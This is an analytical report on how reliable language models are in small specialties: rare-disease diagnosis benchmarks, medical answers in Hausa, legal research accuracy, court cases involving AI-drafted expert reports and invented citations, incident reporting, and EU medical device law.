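The figure of about 40% depends heavily on one well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, which accounts for 405 of the 1,167 less-rare cases in the full collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases dropped to about 10%, while on ultra-rare diseases it stayed between 1.3% and 4.9%. The fall in accuracy from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases was then two- to sixfold, compared with roughly nine- to 25-fold when every patient counted equally.

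It is also unclear whether accuracy depends on how many patients have a disease. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of RareArena, a benchmark of published case reports, found no decline in accuracy as diseases became rarer. Those developers linked accuracy to how often medical papers mention a disease. Jiang's team tried to separate the two factors by comparing diseases with the same number of cases in their collection, and nearly all of the accuracy gap between rarer and more common diseases remained. But a stricter version of the comparison had only 13 pairs of diseases, and nobody outside a model's developers knows how often a disease appears in its training data.

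### A ceiling on accuracy

A doctor might still want a model that is usually wrong if it could pick out the few cases it gets right. Jiang and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how useful such a model could be.

Suppose a model's first suggestion is right for a fraction p of N patients, and the hospital uses that suggestion only for the fraction c about whom the model is most confident. The hospital then has cN answers. The number of correct ones can't be more than cN, and it can't be more than pN, since the model got only pN patients right in the first place. Dividing the smaller of these by cN gives

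accuracy on answered cases ≤ min(1, p/c)

The best small model had an accuracy of p = 4.6% on ultra-rare diseases, which is 46 correct answers per 1,000 patients. If a hospital uses the model's answers for only 100 of those patients (c = 10%), the ceiling on accuracy is 4.6/10, or 46%. At least 54 of the 100 answers will be wrong, even if the hospital chooses the patients perfectly. A better confidence score can't lower that minimum, because it changes which answers the hospital uses and not whether they are right.

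The maximum possible accuracy is higher if the hospital uses fewer answers. If it used only 50, up to 46 could be right, but it would have no suggestion it was willing to rely on for the other 950 patients. A doctor who only wants ideas can also set an easier target. If the right disease can appear anywhere among the five suggestions, four of the eight small models could in principle be right for half of the patients they answered. None of the eight could be right that often with the first suggestion alone.

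The small models fell well short of perfect selection. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same top level of confidence for 92% of patients with ultra-rare diseases and was correct for 5% of them. Qwen2.5-14B did better. It was correct for 18% of the patients in its most confident 16%, where perfect selection would have reached 26%.

For the DeepSeek models, p/c is above 1, so the calculated ceiling is 100%, which rules nothing out. The models' stated confidence did pick out useful answers. But Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on the tenth of patients for whom the models were most confident would require about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, and their whole collection has 4,780.

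### Tools built to rank diseases

Before language models, geneticists had programs that compare a patient's findings with a profile of each known disease. Jiang and colleagues wrote a simple one, which ranked the right disease first for 25.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases and 31.4% of those with less-rare ones. Its accuracy therefore fell much less for the rarer diseases than the language models' accuracy did. Exomiser, a program that clinicians use, ranked the right disease first for 13.3% and 21.2%. These figures understate Exomiser's performance, because it normally also uses the patient's genetic data and ranks genes instead of diseases.

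The 25.6% is uncertain for a different reason. For about 61% of the ultra-rare patients, the paper that described the patient had also supplied part of the disease's profile, so the program was partly matching those patients against their own data. The team removed every finding that only the patient's own paper supported, which cut the program's accuracy from 49.4% to 25.6%. A stricter rule, which removed every finding that paper supported even if other papers supported it too, cut accuracy to 5.2%. At that level, the program is behind DeepSeek and hardly better than the best small models. The true figure is probably between 5.2% and 25.6%.

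The gap between the scores of the first and second diseases is a useful sign of how confident these programs are. On the tenth of ultra-rare patients with the widest gap, Exomiser was right 29% of the time and the team's own program 81%, although the 81% fell to about 12% under the stricter rule. Patients whom doctors have already examined thoroughly are also more likely to have a wide gap. None of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings qualified as a confident case, so the gap would be of little use to a family doctor at a first appointment.

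A larger comparison on 5,213 published cases also found general models less accurate than the traditional tools (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). The best language model tested was probably o1-preview, from 2024. As in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the models received only coded findings.

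### Coded findings and hospital notes

Doctors who consult ChatGPT usually describe the patient in their own words, so a test on coded findings may underestimate what the model can do. Two Chinese teams measured the difference by giving the same model either the full hospital notes or only the findings that software extracted from them.

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained on rare-disease records. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but smaller model, RaDaR.

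| Model and hospital | What counts as right | Full notes | Extracted findings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareSeek-R1, hospitals that supplied its training data | First suggestion | 68.4% | 19.2% |
| RaDaR, Peking Union | Any of five | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| RaDaR, Xuanwu | Any of five | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| RaDaR, Xijing | Any of five | 84.1% | 55.6% |

Some of the loss comes from mistakes by the extraction software. The rest comes from information the codes can't record, such as scans, family history and how the patient responded to treatment. Yang and colleagues also mention genetic findings, which can nearly reveal the diagnosis. A doctor who already has a genetic result needs less help than one seeing the patient for the first time.

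General models benefit from full notes too. On 283 cases from hospitals that had not supplied training data, GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57.8%, compared with 71.9% for RareSeek-R1. At Peking Union, the open-weight gpt-oss-120B included the right disease among its five suggestions for 62.1% of patients, less than five percentage points behind RaDaR. A hospital that can't get a specialised model would lose some accuracy with a general one but still do much better than the coded-findings tests suggest.

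RareSeek-R1 was right 68.4% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied widely by specialty. It was right more than 80% of the time on rare cancers and rheumatic diseases, but only 49.8% of the time on metabolic disorders and 28.6% on rare immune disorders. An immunologist who relied on the average would expect more than twice the model's actual accuracy in that field.

*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest results for hospital patients. It covers 145 patients whose American hospital notes included a confirmed rare disease. The team used a language model to extract an average of 128 findings per patient, then gave five open-weight models the findings without the notes. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked a correct disease first for 19.3% of patients and included one among its ten suggestions for 35.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is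 about 14% to 26%.

That is almost the same as RareSeek-R1's 19.2% on extracted findings, so *MIMIC-RD* may measure how models handle long lists of findings more than how they handle hospital patients. Many of the 128 findings were presumably unrelated to the rare disease, and the models had no notes to help them tell which mattered. OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama, scored 11.0%, lower than the general Llama model.

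### Search tools and training overlap

A model that can look up a disease doesn't need to have learned about it in training. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, gave GPT-5.4 access to medical databases and a written procedure for using them. The procedure has the model start from the most specific findings, list candidate genes, argue for and against each disease, and search for recently described diseases if any findings remain unexplained. The team wrote it by running the model on 50 cases, working out where its reasoning failed, and having clinicians approve each change. They called the result liteOdyssey.

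| Patients | Model alone, right disease first | liteOdyssey, right disease first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,243 public cases | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Those whose disease a major rare-disease database didn't list | 10.7% | 60.7% |
| 515 patients of the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network | 16.7% | 20.4% |

On the public cases, the tools nearly eliminated the disadvantage of an obscure disease. The procedure also worked for other models without retraining. A version of Qwen3.6 that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time reached 57.2% on the public cases from the collection used by Jiang and colleagues. That is encouraging for hospitals that have to run their own model, although this one sometimes got stuck in a loop and never finished.

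The gain was much smaller for the network's patients, where 3.7 points amounts to about 19 more correct diagnoses among 515 people. These patients are unusually hard to diagnose, since ordinary investigations had already failed to explain their illness, and the team used GPT-5.3 for them. The public cases may also have shown a larger gain because they come from published reports. A literature search could in principle lead a model to a paper about the same patient, or at least to the paper that first described the disease, whereas no such paper exists for a new patient.

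Models may also have seen the test cases in training. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined 19 results from 15 studies in their meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. On average, the models ranked the right disease first in 43.3% of cases, but the researchers rated every result at high risk of bias, 18 of them partly because the test and training data might overlap. MINT, one of the systems they reviewed, scored 47.6% on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on other diseases.

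A single system's score can vary widely with the patients it is tested on. DeepRare, which combines a language model with search tools, ranged from 29% on one set of patients to 73% on another. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reported that DeepRare scored 64.4%, compared with 54.6% for physicians. But when the RaDaR team tested DeepRare on records from three Chinese hospitals, it scored 21 to 35 points below RaDaR, partly because DeepRare first reduces the notes to coded findings.

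Rarity explains some of this variation. The meta-analysis found average accuracy of 21.7% on a collection of cases in which about half the diseases were ultra-rare, and 52.0% on one where the share was 29%. But models working alone scored 16–20% on one collection and 32–46% on another with almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases. The first had one case per disease, while the second had several cases of many diseases.

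### Whether models help doctors diagnose

The RaDaR team ran a randomised trial, which is stronger evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score. They assigned 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals to diagnose five cases in their own specialty, using internet search either alone or with RaDaR. Seventy-six physicians finished. The physicians with RaDaR were 21.4 percentage points more accurate.

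The trial compared RaDaR with internet search, so it can't show whether a general model would have helped as much. The small gap between RaDaR and gpt-oss-120B at Peking Union suggests a general model might have provided much of the benefit. The physicians also knew they were in a diagnosis study, and may have thought about rare diseases more than they would in a busy clinic.

In a second study, the team reviewed the records of 113 patients and gave RaDaR the information available at each visit. For 61% of them, RaDaR included the eventual diagnosis in a list of up to ten suggestions before the doctors first recorded suspecting it. The average lead was just under two months. Since all 113 patients had a rare disease, the team couldn't count false alarms. A doctor who investigated ten suggestions at every visit would order many unnecessary tests.

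A different team built RareLens, which combines the answers of several language models (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, *RareLens*, 2026). Given only the history and examination from the first visit, GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57.1% of cases and RareLens in 65.5%. With laboratory and imaging results added, the figures rose to 81.0% and 88.4%. The cases came from published reports and an American hospital database, so overlap with the models' training data may have raised all four figures.

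RareLens also screens for patients who might have a rare disease. On the test data, 82% of the patients it flagged had one, but rare diseases made up about 27% of the dataset. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients who visit a clinic have a rare disease, which is within the usual estimates for the population. With the reported sensitivity of 77.8% and specificity of 93.5%, RareLens would flag 39 of the 50, along with 62 of the other 950. Only about 39% of the flagged patients would have a rare disease. Screening could still be worthwhile at that rate if the next step is a blood test, but less so if it is surgery.

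### A language as a small field

A patient may ask about a common disease in a language that models cover poorly. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and neighbouring countries, but models have seen little text in it compared with English. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and put them to six models in English and Hausa. In one question, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment. The right answer is no, because the course lasts six months and stopping early can produce drug-resistant disease.

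Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one and –1 for a harmful one. Five small models that run on local computers averaged 1.57 in English and –0.03 in Hausa. A leading hosted model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

Among the small models, MedGemma, a medical model, usually ran out of time before it produced an answer, and Llama 3.1 sometimes replied in Swahili. Others confidently gave wrong advice, which is more dangerous because a patient might follow it. The two medical models did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, perhaps because their medical training was in English.

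The study scored only 128 answers. Five models answering 12 questions in two languages would account for 120 of them, leaving about eight from the hosted model. Service errors prevented the team from collecting the rest. The scorers weren't clinicians, and they often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Depending on how the team settled those disagreements, 25% or 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful. The drop between languages is too large for these problems to account for, but there is little evidence that leading models are safe in Hausa.

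A much larger test points the other way. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri et al., 2025) turned 4,917 coded cases into short descriptions in ten languages, and models performed about equally well in all of them. But accuracy was low; the meta-analysis lists 19.9% for GPT-4o in this study. The descriptions were also generated from standard codes, so they lack the idioms and mixed vocabulary of real patients. One Hausa question accidentally included a Yoruba word for a herbal remedy, which confused the models.

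A country's clinical guidelines can be a small field even when models know the language well. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds a conversation around each of 32,155 recommendations, mostly from nine countries and regions. GPT-5, the best of eight models, followed the recommendation in 63% of conversations but could name the guideline it came from in only 30%. Even a benchmark of this size has few examples from small specialties, with about 100 recommendations each from plastic surgery and nuclear medicine, compared with more than 6,000 from paediatrics.

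### Court level and jurisdiction

Lawyers face the same problem more acutely, because a correct answer in one jurisdiction can be wrong in another. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) asked four models factual questions about US federal cases, such as which judge wrote the opinion. GPT-4 gave false answers at least 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models made the most errors on cases from district courts, the lowest level, and the fewest on Supreme Court cases. They also did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones.

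Those error rates are out of date, because the models had to answer from memory and developers have since replaced them. The pattern is still informative because it resembles the one in rare diseases. Thousands of books and articles discuss a famous Supreme Court decision, while a routine district court ruling may appear in only one database.

Legal research products try to solve this by searching for cases before they answer. In tests from 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025) found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without search. The gap between general and legal tools had narrowed by October 2025, when the *Vals Legal AI Report* on legal research put ChatGPT within a few points of three specialised products. All four scored above the lawyers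 who answered the same questions. The legal products were better at citing suitable authorities, which matters because lawyers have to check the answers and could be sanctioned for false citations.

An overall score like this is of limited use to a deportation lawyer. In the United States, whether a criminal conviction makes someone deportable often depends on how the wording of a state's law compares with a federal definition, not on what the person did. A model can learn the method of comparison from many sources, but the answer for one state's burglary law may rest on one or two decisions, and federal appeals courts in different regions can disagree.

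A test for deportation law would need results for each of the 12 regional appeals courts. With 300 questions, it would have only 25 per court, too few to rule out a 10% error rate. A client who receives a wrong answer may plead guilty without knowing that the conviction will lead to deportation.

Search should help more in some small areas of law than in others. The deadline for a criminal appeal is usually in a public rule, so a model with search can find it and a lawyer can check it quickly. Child protection is harder because many of the relevant judgments may not be public. In England and Wales, for example, family courts usually sit in private and publish only a minority of their judgments. A model can't find an unpublished judgment by searching, and anyone writing a test would have trouble finding real cases, as process engineers do when hazard studies are confidential.

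### Does accuracy fall in both professions?

In medicine, fairly recent models still do worse on rare cases when they work alone from coded findings. The gap is much smaller when they have good search tools, at least on published cases. In law, Dahl and colleagues found that models similarly did worse on district court cases than on Supreme Court cases, but the study covered only models from 2023, without search. The overall scores in the later comparison of ChatGPT with legal products don't show whether this gap has disappeared.

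There is reason to expect a smaller fall in accuracy in law, because many court decisions are public and a model that finds the right statute can often reason from its wording, whereas it cannot deduce the symptoms of a disease it has never read about. But both sets of results fit the idea that accuracy depends on how much text exists about a subject and whether the model can find it. If so, the number of patients or cases is a poor guide to where models are weak. A model could do well on a disease with forty patients and a detailed literature, and badly on a type of child-protection case that courts hear every week in private.

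## Court records and incident reports

One of the best-documented cases of an engineer relying on a general-purpose model in a narrow field comes from a lawsuit over a gas explosion in Houston. The engineer used ChatGPT to write most of an expert report on the servicing of gas detectors, and the other side's lawyers obtained his prompts. Outside court, doctors and engineers seldom face an opponent who can demand their working papers. Documented harm from their use of general models in small specialties is very hard to find.

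### The Watson Grinding explosion

On 24 January 2020, an explosion at Watson Grinding and Manufacturing, a factory in northwest Houston, killed three people and damaged hundreds of homes. Federal investigators found that a propylene hose had come loose and that the gas ignited when an employee turned on the lights. *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims* (Jones, 2025) reported that the factory's gas alarm never sounded. More than 1,900 people and businesses have since brought claims against several companies, including 3M. In a July 2026 filing, 3M told investors that the claims against it concern work on the gas detectors by Detcon, a subsidiary it sold in August 2019.

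3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer, to judge whether that work met the standard of care, meaning the care a competent technician would have taken. He charged $90,000 for a 30-page report, or about 190 hours at $475 an hour, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). On 10 June 2026, he asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M and to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". ChatGPT returned a draft 17 minutes later, according to Swift's *AI prompts in discovery* (2026). The draft noted that dividing legal fault was a matter for the court, then assigned 3M "0% technical causative responsibility".

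The plaintiffs' lawyers became suspicious when they saw a five-page "citation overlay" that looked like the work of an AI model. They were questioning Autenrieth under oath before the trial, and the questioning stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of his ChatGPT logs. *'Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault'* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, made the prompts widely known.

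The two sides argued about how much of the report Autenrieth had written. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of it, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Autenrieth admitted in court that ChatGPT had written most of the report but stood by his expert credentials, Irish Legal News reported. By then 3M had tried to disqualify Autenrieth, its own witness, and the plaintiffs had called him to testify instead.

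On 10 August 2026, the jury found 3M 30% responsible for the explosion. Most reports put the award at $61.5 million, and Arnold & Itkin, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says it went to 24 survivors. Casady (2026) reports $62.3 million and 30 plaintiffs in *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M*. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

Earlier trials show that juries could find for or against 3M without the ChatGPT logs, so it would be a mistake to credit the August verdict to the logs, though they may have swayed someone. Two juries found 3M partly liable in 2025, before Autenrieth wrote his report, and one of them awarded $118 million to seven people. *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reported that another jury unanimously cleared 3M in May 2026. The August jurors told the judge four times that they were deadlocked 9–3, one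 vote short of the ten that a Texas civil jury needs.

The explosion happened almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT also had no part in causing it. AI was used later, when lawyers and engineers were arguing over who was to blame.

### A biased request and an untested tool

Autenrieth asked the model for a conclusion and for the reasoning to support it. It would have been just as wrong to ask a junior engineer for this, and still wrong if the model were always right about gas detectors. Swift suspects that many paid experts reach the findings their clients want, and argues that the only difference with a chatbot is that they have to make the request explicitly, in writing.

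Relying on an untested tool is a separate fault. Even if Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT in neutral words whether the technician had calibrated the detectors properly, he would still have needed to know how often ChatGPT is right about such questions, and there is no sign that anyone had measured that. He also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" If he didn't recognise the equipment, he was poorly placed to notice a wrong answer, but he may have known what it was and wanted to see whether ChatGPT did.

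The prompts quoted in the press clearly show the bias, but they don't show a technical mistake by ChatGPT about the detectors. The case is therefore good evidence that an engineer may delegate most of a safety opinion to a general-purpose model, though it provides almost no evidence of how well the model did the work.

American judges sometimes ask whether anyone has tested an expert's software. Drug & Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) quotes a ruling that rejected an expert's "own untested conclusion" that his computer model could reliably be applied to the case. The court treated testing as a condition for admitting a program's results. AICPA & CIMA, two accounting bodies, focus instead on the expert's understanding. They advise experts never to testify to something they don't fully understand and hold as their own opinion, even if technology helped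 them develop it. An expert who can explain and check every step of a calculation has less need to know how often the tool makes mistakes.

Judges can sometimes rule on an expert's use of AI without considering whether the model was tested. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a lawsuit over an axe whose head could separate from its handle. The plaintiff's expert thought the maker should have secured the head with a pin. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head, and the answer matched his opinion. The judge let him testify because there was "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired his judgment, a reason that didn't depend on whether ChatGPT gives reliable answers about axes.

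### Invented citations

The largest public collection of AI errors in professional work consists of court decisions about invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI model. It passed 500 cases before the end of 2025 and has grown since. Lawyers filed some of the documents containing this material, but people representing themselves filed a large share. Charlotin records the court, the kind of party, the type of error and the penalty. To break the cases down by area of law, someone would have to read and classify the decisions.

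Individual cases come from many fields. In September 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, because three of his filings relied on fictitious or inaccurate citations (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

A client can lose a case because of an expert's false citations. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, warn of this in intellectual property lawsuits, which almost always depend on expert testimony, and note that the errors may go unnoticed until after the other side has received the report. A US Army nurse sued Thesis Nootropics, a supplement maker, claiming that its products contained amphetamines. In August 2026, a federal judge in Washington State threw out her expert's report because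 it cited sources that didn't exist, and the lawsuit failed (Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*). The nurse's lawyer had helped prepare the expert reports, and the expert apparently never checked the false citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that the lawyer conceded they came from two AI tools, which she said she didn't understand how to use.

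The nurse's case is probably the clearest example here of AI use harming a client in a technical field. But the judge rejected the expert because of the citations, not because a model had given a wrong answer about amphetamines. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, describes a case in which another court, however, admitted an expert's report despite mistaken citations from an AI tool. The plaintiffs in that case argued that the expert had explained the errors openly when the other side questioned him.

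Errors can also threaten a person's liberty. Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, used ChatGPT to summarise the trial of a client who was appealing against a murder conviction and a life sentence, according to The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026). His brief to the New Mexico Supreme Court described witnesses who didn't exist and police testimony that nobody had given. *Lawyer Files ChatGPT's False Claims in Murder Appeal* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the court held him in contempt in September 2026 and ordered him to pay $5,000, and that he also faces disciplinary proceedings.

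This task was risky because the facts of one trial appear in one transcript, even though murder appeals aren't an obscure area of law and summarising a document is among the most common uses of ChatGPT. A model may well have learned about a famous Supreme Court decision in training, but its training can't supply the parts of a trial transcript it wasn't given. Both Aarons and the prosecutors could have found the errors by comparing the brief with the transcript.

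### Errors that nobody looks up

A citation to a case that doesn't exist is easy to catch, because the opposing lawyer can search for the case in a legal database. She doesn't need to know much about the area of law, and she has a strong incentive to tell the judge. The same check works outside court. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on Australia's welfare compliance system cited papers that didn't exist. Deloitte had charged about A$440,000 for the report and repaid the final instalment.

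A wrong reading of an obscure rule is much harder to catch. Suppose a lawyer asks ChatGPT whether pleading guilty to burglary under one state's law would make a client deportable. ChatGPT says it would not and cites a real decision from a federal appeals court, but the decision concerned an older version of the state's law. Anyone who looks up the citation will find it, but to notice the mistake they have to study the decision and know that the legislature has since changed the law's wording.

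The prosecutor might know that but has no particular reason to check. The lawyer gives this advice in a private conversation and files nothing in court, so neither the prosecutor nor the judge sees the reasoning. The client may discover the mistake only years later, when the immigration authorities act against him, and by then his lawyer may not remember using ChatGPT.

Charlotin's database includes misrepresented decisions and false quotations, but only those that somebody noticed and a judge then wrote about. The database therefore almost certainly overstates the proportion of AI errors in legal work that are invented cases. It could also mislead anyone using it to track progress. If lawyers switched to models that search for real cases before answering, the number of invented citations would probably fall sharply, but the number of misread decisions might hardly change.

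### Reports from engineers and doctors

British engineers can report safety problems to CROSS, a confidential scheme for structural and fire safety. CROSS removes identifying details and publishes the reports with comments from a panel of experts. In *What we're learning from CROSS*, Livesey (2025), the scheme's head of operations, counts more than 1,000 published reports in twenty years, or about one a week.

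One of the reports shows how much detail the scheme can provide. The walls on two floors of a house didn't line up, so the first floor needed a concrete slab to carry the load from the upper walls to the lower ones. To save time, the designers entered the masonry walls into their software as thin concrete walls. The software treated these as stiff beams that helped carry the load, so it underestimated how far the slab would bend and how much steel it needed. The builders put in less than half the required reinforcement, and the slab cracked. Nobody had done a simple hand calculation or asked an independent engineer to review the model.

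This was ordinary engineering software, but a chatbot's advice could lead to a similar mistake. An engineer who reads the report learns exactly what to look for, but the report doesn't show how many other slabs have the same fault. The designers of this slab might never have found the error if it had been smaller, because a slab with nine-tenths of the steel it needs could easily stand for years without cracking.

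CROSS would also have trouble recognising an error that began with ChatGPT. An engineer who finds a wrong formula in a colleague's calculations may not know where the colleague got it. Livesey says that poor checking and gaps in competence are among the problems that recur. A report about a chatbot's mistake could be filed under either without mentioning a chatbot.

ECRI put the misuse of chatbots at the top of its annual list of health technology hazards, but its electrode example was a test question, and no patient was burned. The ranking is a warning from experts about what could go wrong, not a count of injuries.

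Doctors also publish reports of unusual cases. A 2025 report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* described a man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and needed hospital treatment. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't establish what advice he had received. The case may have been published partly because the patient had acted on his own, since a doctor who had harmed a patient after consulting ChatGPT would have to report her own mistake.

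Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on the press. The entry on the 3M expert, *Incident 1645* in the AI Incident Database, rests on a single news report, a republished copy of Koebler's article. It lists the plaintiffs among those harmed, although they exposed the prompts and won the case. Under "similar incidents", the site's text-matching software suggested Tesla crashes and defamatory search suggestions. In August 2026, the database showed only the 3M case under "engineers", although other engineers must have had trouble with AI. Journalists covered this case because three people had died, a large company was involved and the prompts were embarrassing.

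There appears to be no well-documented public case of someone being injured because a doctor or an engineer relied on a general-purpose model in a small specialty. This could mean that such injuries are rare or that people rarely discover and report them.

### Why a count of failures is not a rate

None of these records show how often professionals used a model, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Courts don't list the filings in which a lawyer used ChatGPT and every citation was correct, so if Charlotin's database listed 1,000 cases, they might come from 10,000 AI-assisted filings or 10 million.

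Even a reliable count of uses wouldn't be enough, because most errors never become reports. The expected number of reports in a year is

R = U × e × a × d × r

where U is the number of questions that practitioners ask, e is the share the model gets wrong, a is the share of wrong answers that practitioners act on, d is the share of the resulting mistakes that somebody later traces to the model, and r is the share of those that somebody reports. A public record shows only R. The same R can result from a good model in a field where people report everything, or from a bad model in a field where they report almost nothing.

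Take a field of 500 practitioners who each ask a model 50 questions a year. Suppose they catch nine out of ten wrong answers before acting on them, somebody later traces one in ten of the remaining mistakes to the model, and one in ten of those leads to a report. These shares are guesses, but they show how little a year without reports would reveal:

| | Model wrong 2% of the time | Model wrong 0.02% of the time |
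|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 5 |
| Wrong answers that practitioners act on | 50 | 0.5 |
| Mistakes that somebody traces to the model | 5 | 0.05 |
| Expected reports | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Chance of a year with no reports | 61% | 99.5% |

Even for the worse model, which is wrong a hundred times as often, the most likely result is a year with no reports. Someone who initially thought the two error rates equally likely would, after one such year, still put the chance of the higher rate at 38%. Lowering that to below 1% would take about ten years without a report, far longer than a model usually stays current.

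### Few failures or few reports

The small number of recorded cases is some evidence that harm is rare. Doctors have used AI on a very large scale, and Harvard's study of OpenEvidence alone covered about 271 million questions. If AI advice often led to sudden and obvious disasters, newspapers would surely have reported some of them. Many professionals also use a model only to check what they already think, as nine of the 17 German trainee doctors did, and a wrong answer does less harm if the doctor ignores it.

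Looking across many fields strengthens this reading somewhat. If a thousand small specialties were all like the worse case in the table, they would produce about 500 reports a year. Finding only a handful would suggest that at least one of the guesses was too pessimistic, but it wouldn't show which one. The models may be more accurate than assumed, practitioners may catch more errors, or far fewer than one in a hundred harmful mistakes may lead to a report.

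Incidents in these fields may well be underreported. Most of the court cases came to light because an opponent had a motive to look for errors and the power to demand documents. A doctor considering a rare diagnosis or an engineer approving an old floor has no such opponent, and may never learn that the advice was wrong. When something goes wrong, the professional has a strong reason not to mention ChatGPT, especially if the employer never approved it.

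The lack of reports is decent evidence against frequent, conspicuous disasters in professions as large as medicine. It provides very little evidence about a specialty with a few hundred practitioners, where even a fairly unreliable model could go years without a public failure. Better reporting would quickly make a lack of reports more informative. In the table's worse case, if everyone who traced a mistake to the model reported it, the expected number of reports would rise from one every two years to five a year, and the chance of a year with none would fall from 61% to 0.7%.

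Tracing a mistake to a model usually requires a record of the conversation, and these records may become harder to find. A US district judge has held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions, so the other side was entitled to them. The team hadn't kept a complete record, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Swift expects people to become more careful about what they type, for example by asking a model for five ways to frame a report and choosing the one that suits the client. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by storing each question and answer with the patient's notes, so a doctor reviewing the case later could see whether the mistake began with the model.

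## Who is responsible under current rules

When a doctor harms a patient by following ChatGPT's advice on a rare disease, current rules put most of the responsibility on the doctor. OpenAI usually has no legal duty to test ChatGPT on that disease, because product law bases testing requirements on the uses a maker states. Engineers and lawyers are in much the same position, though fewer laws cover their tools.

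### Intended purpose in European device law

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising, sales statements and clinical evaluation establish that purpose. Before selling a device, the manufacturer must show that it meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements, partly with clinical evidence.

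MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), endorsed by a group representing all the member states, explains how to apply this to software. A program that only stores, sends or looks up information is not a device. To count as one, it must do more with the data, for a medical purpose and for the benefit of an individual patient. A program that estimates a patient's risk of prostate cancer from his age and test results is therefore a device, but one that finds papers on prostate cancer is not. The risk of harm does not affect whether a program counts as a device, so a dangerous program can fall outside the regulation if its maker does not intend it for a medical purpose. The group revised the guidance in June 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* (2025).

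ChatGPT can find papers or assess a patient, depending on the prompt. In Clifford Chance's *Is ChatGPT a medical device?* (2023), a lawyer named Frost thought its functions probably amounted to diagnosis, but emphasised that the manufacturer's intended purpose comes first. The MHRA, Britain's device regulator, took a similar view in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). A general model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but a model adapted for medical purposes probably is one.

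The European Court of Justice dealt with a similar question in 2012, under the previous law. BioSemi sold a system that recorded brain activity, and a competitor, Brain Products, argued that BioSemi needed to certify it as a medical device. The court held that a product did not need this certification if its manufacturer had not designed it for medical use.

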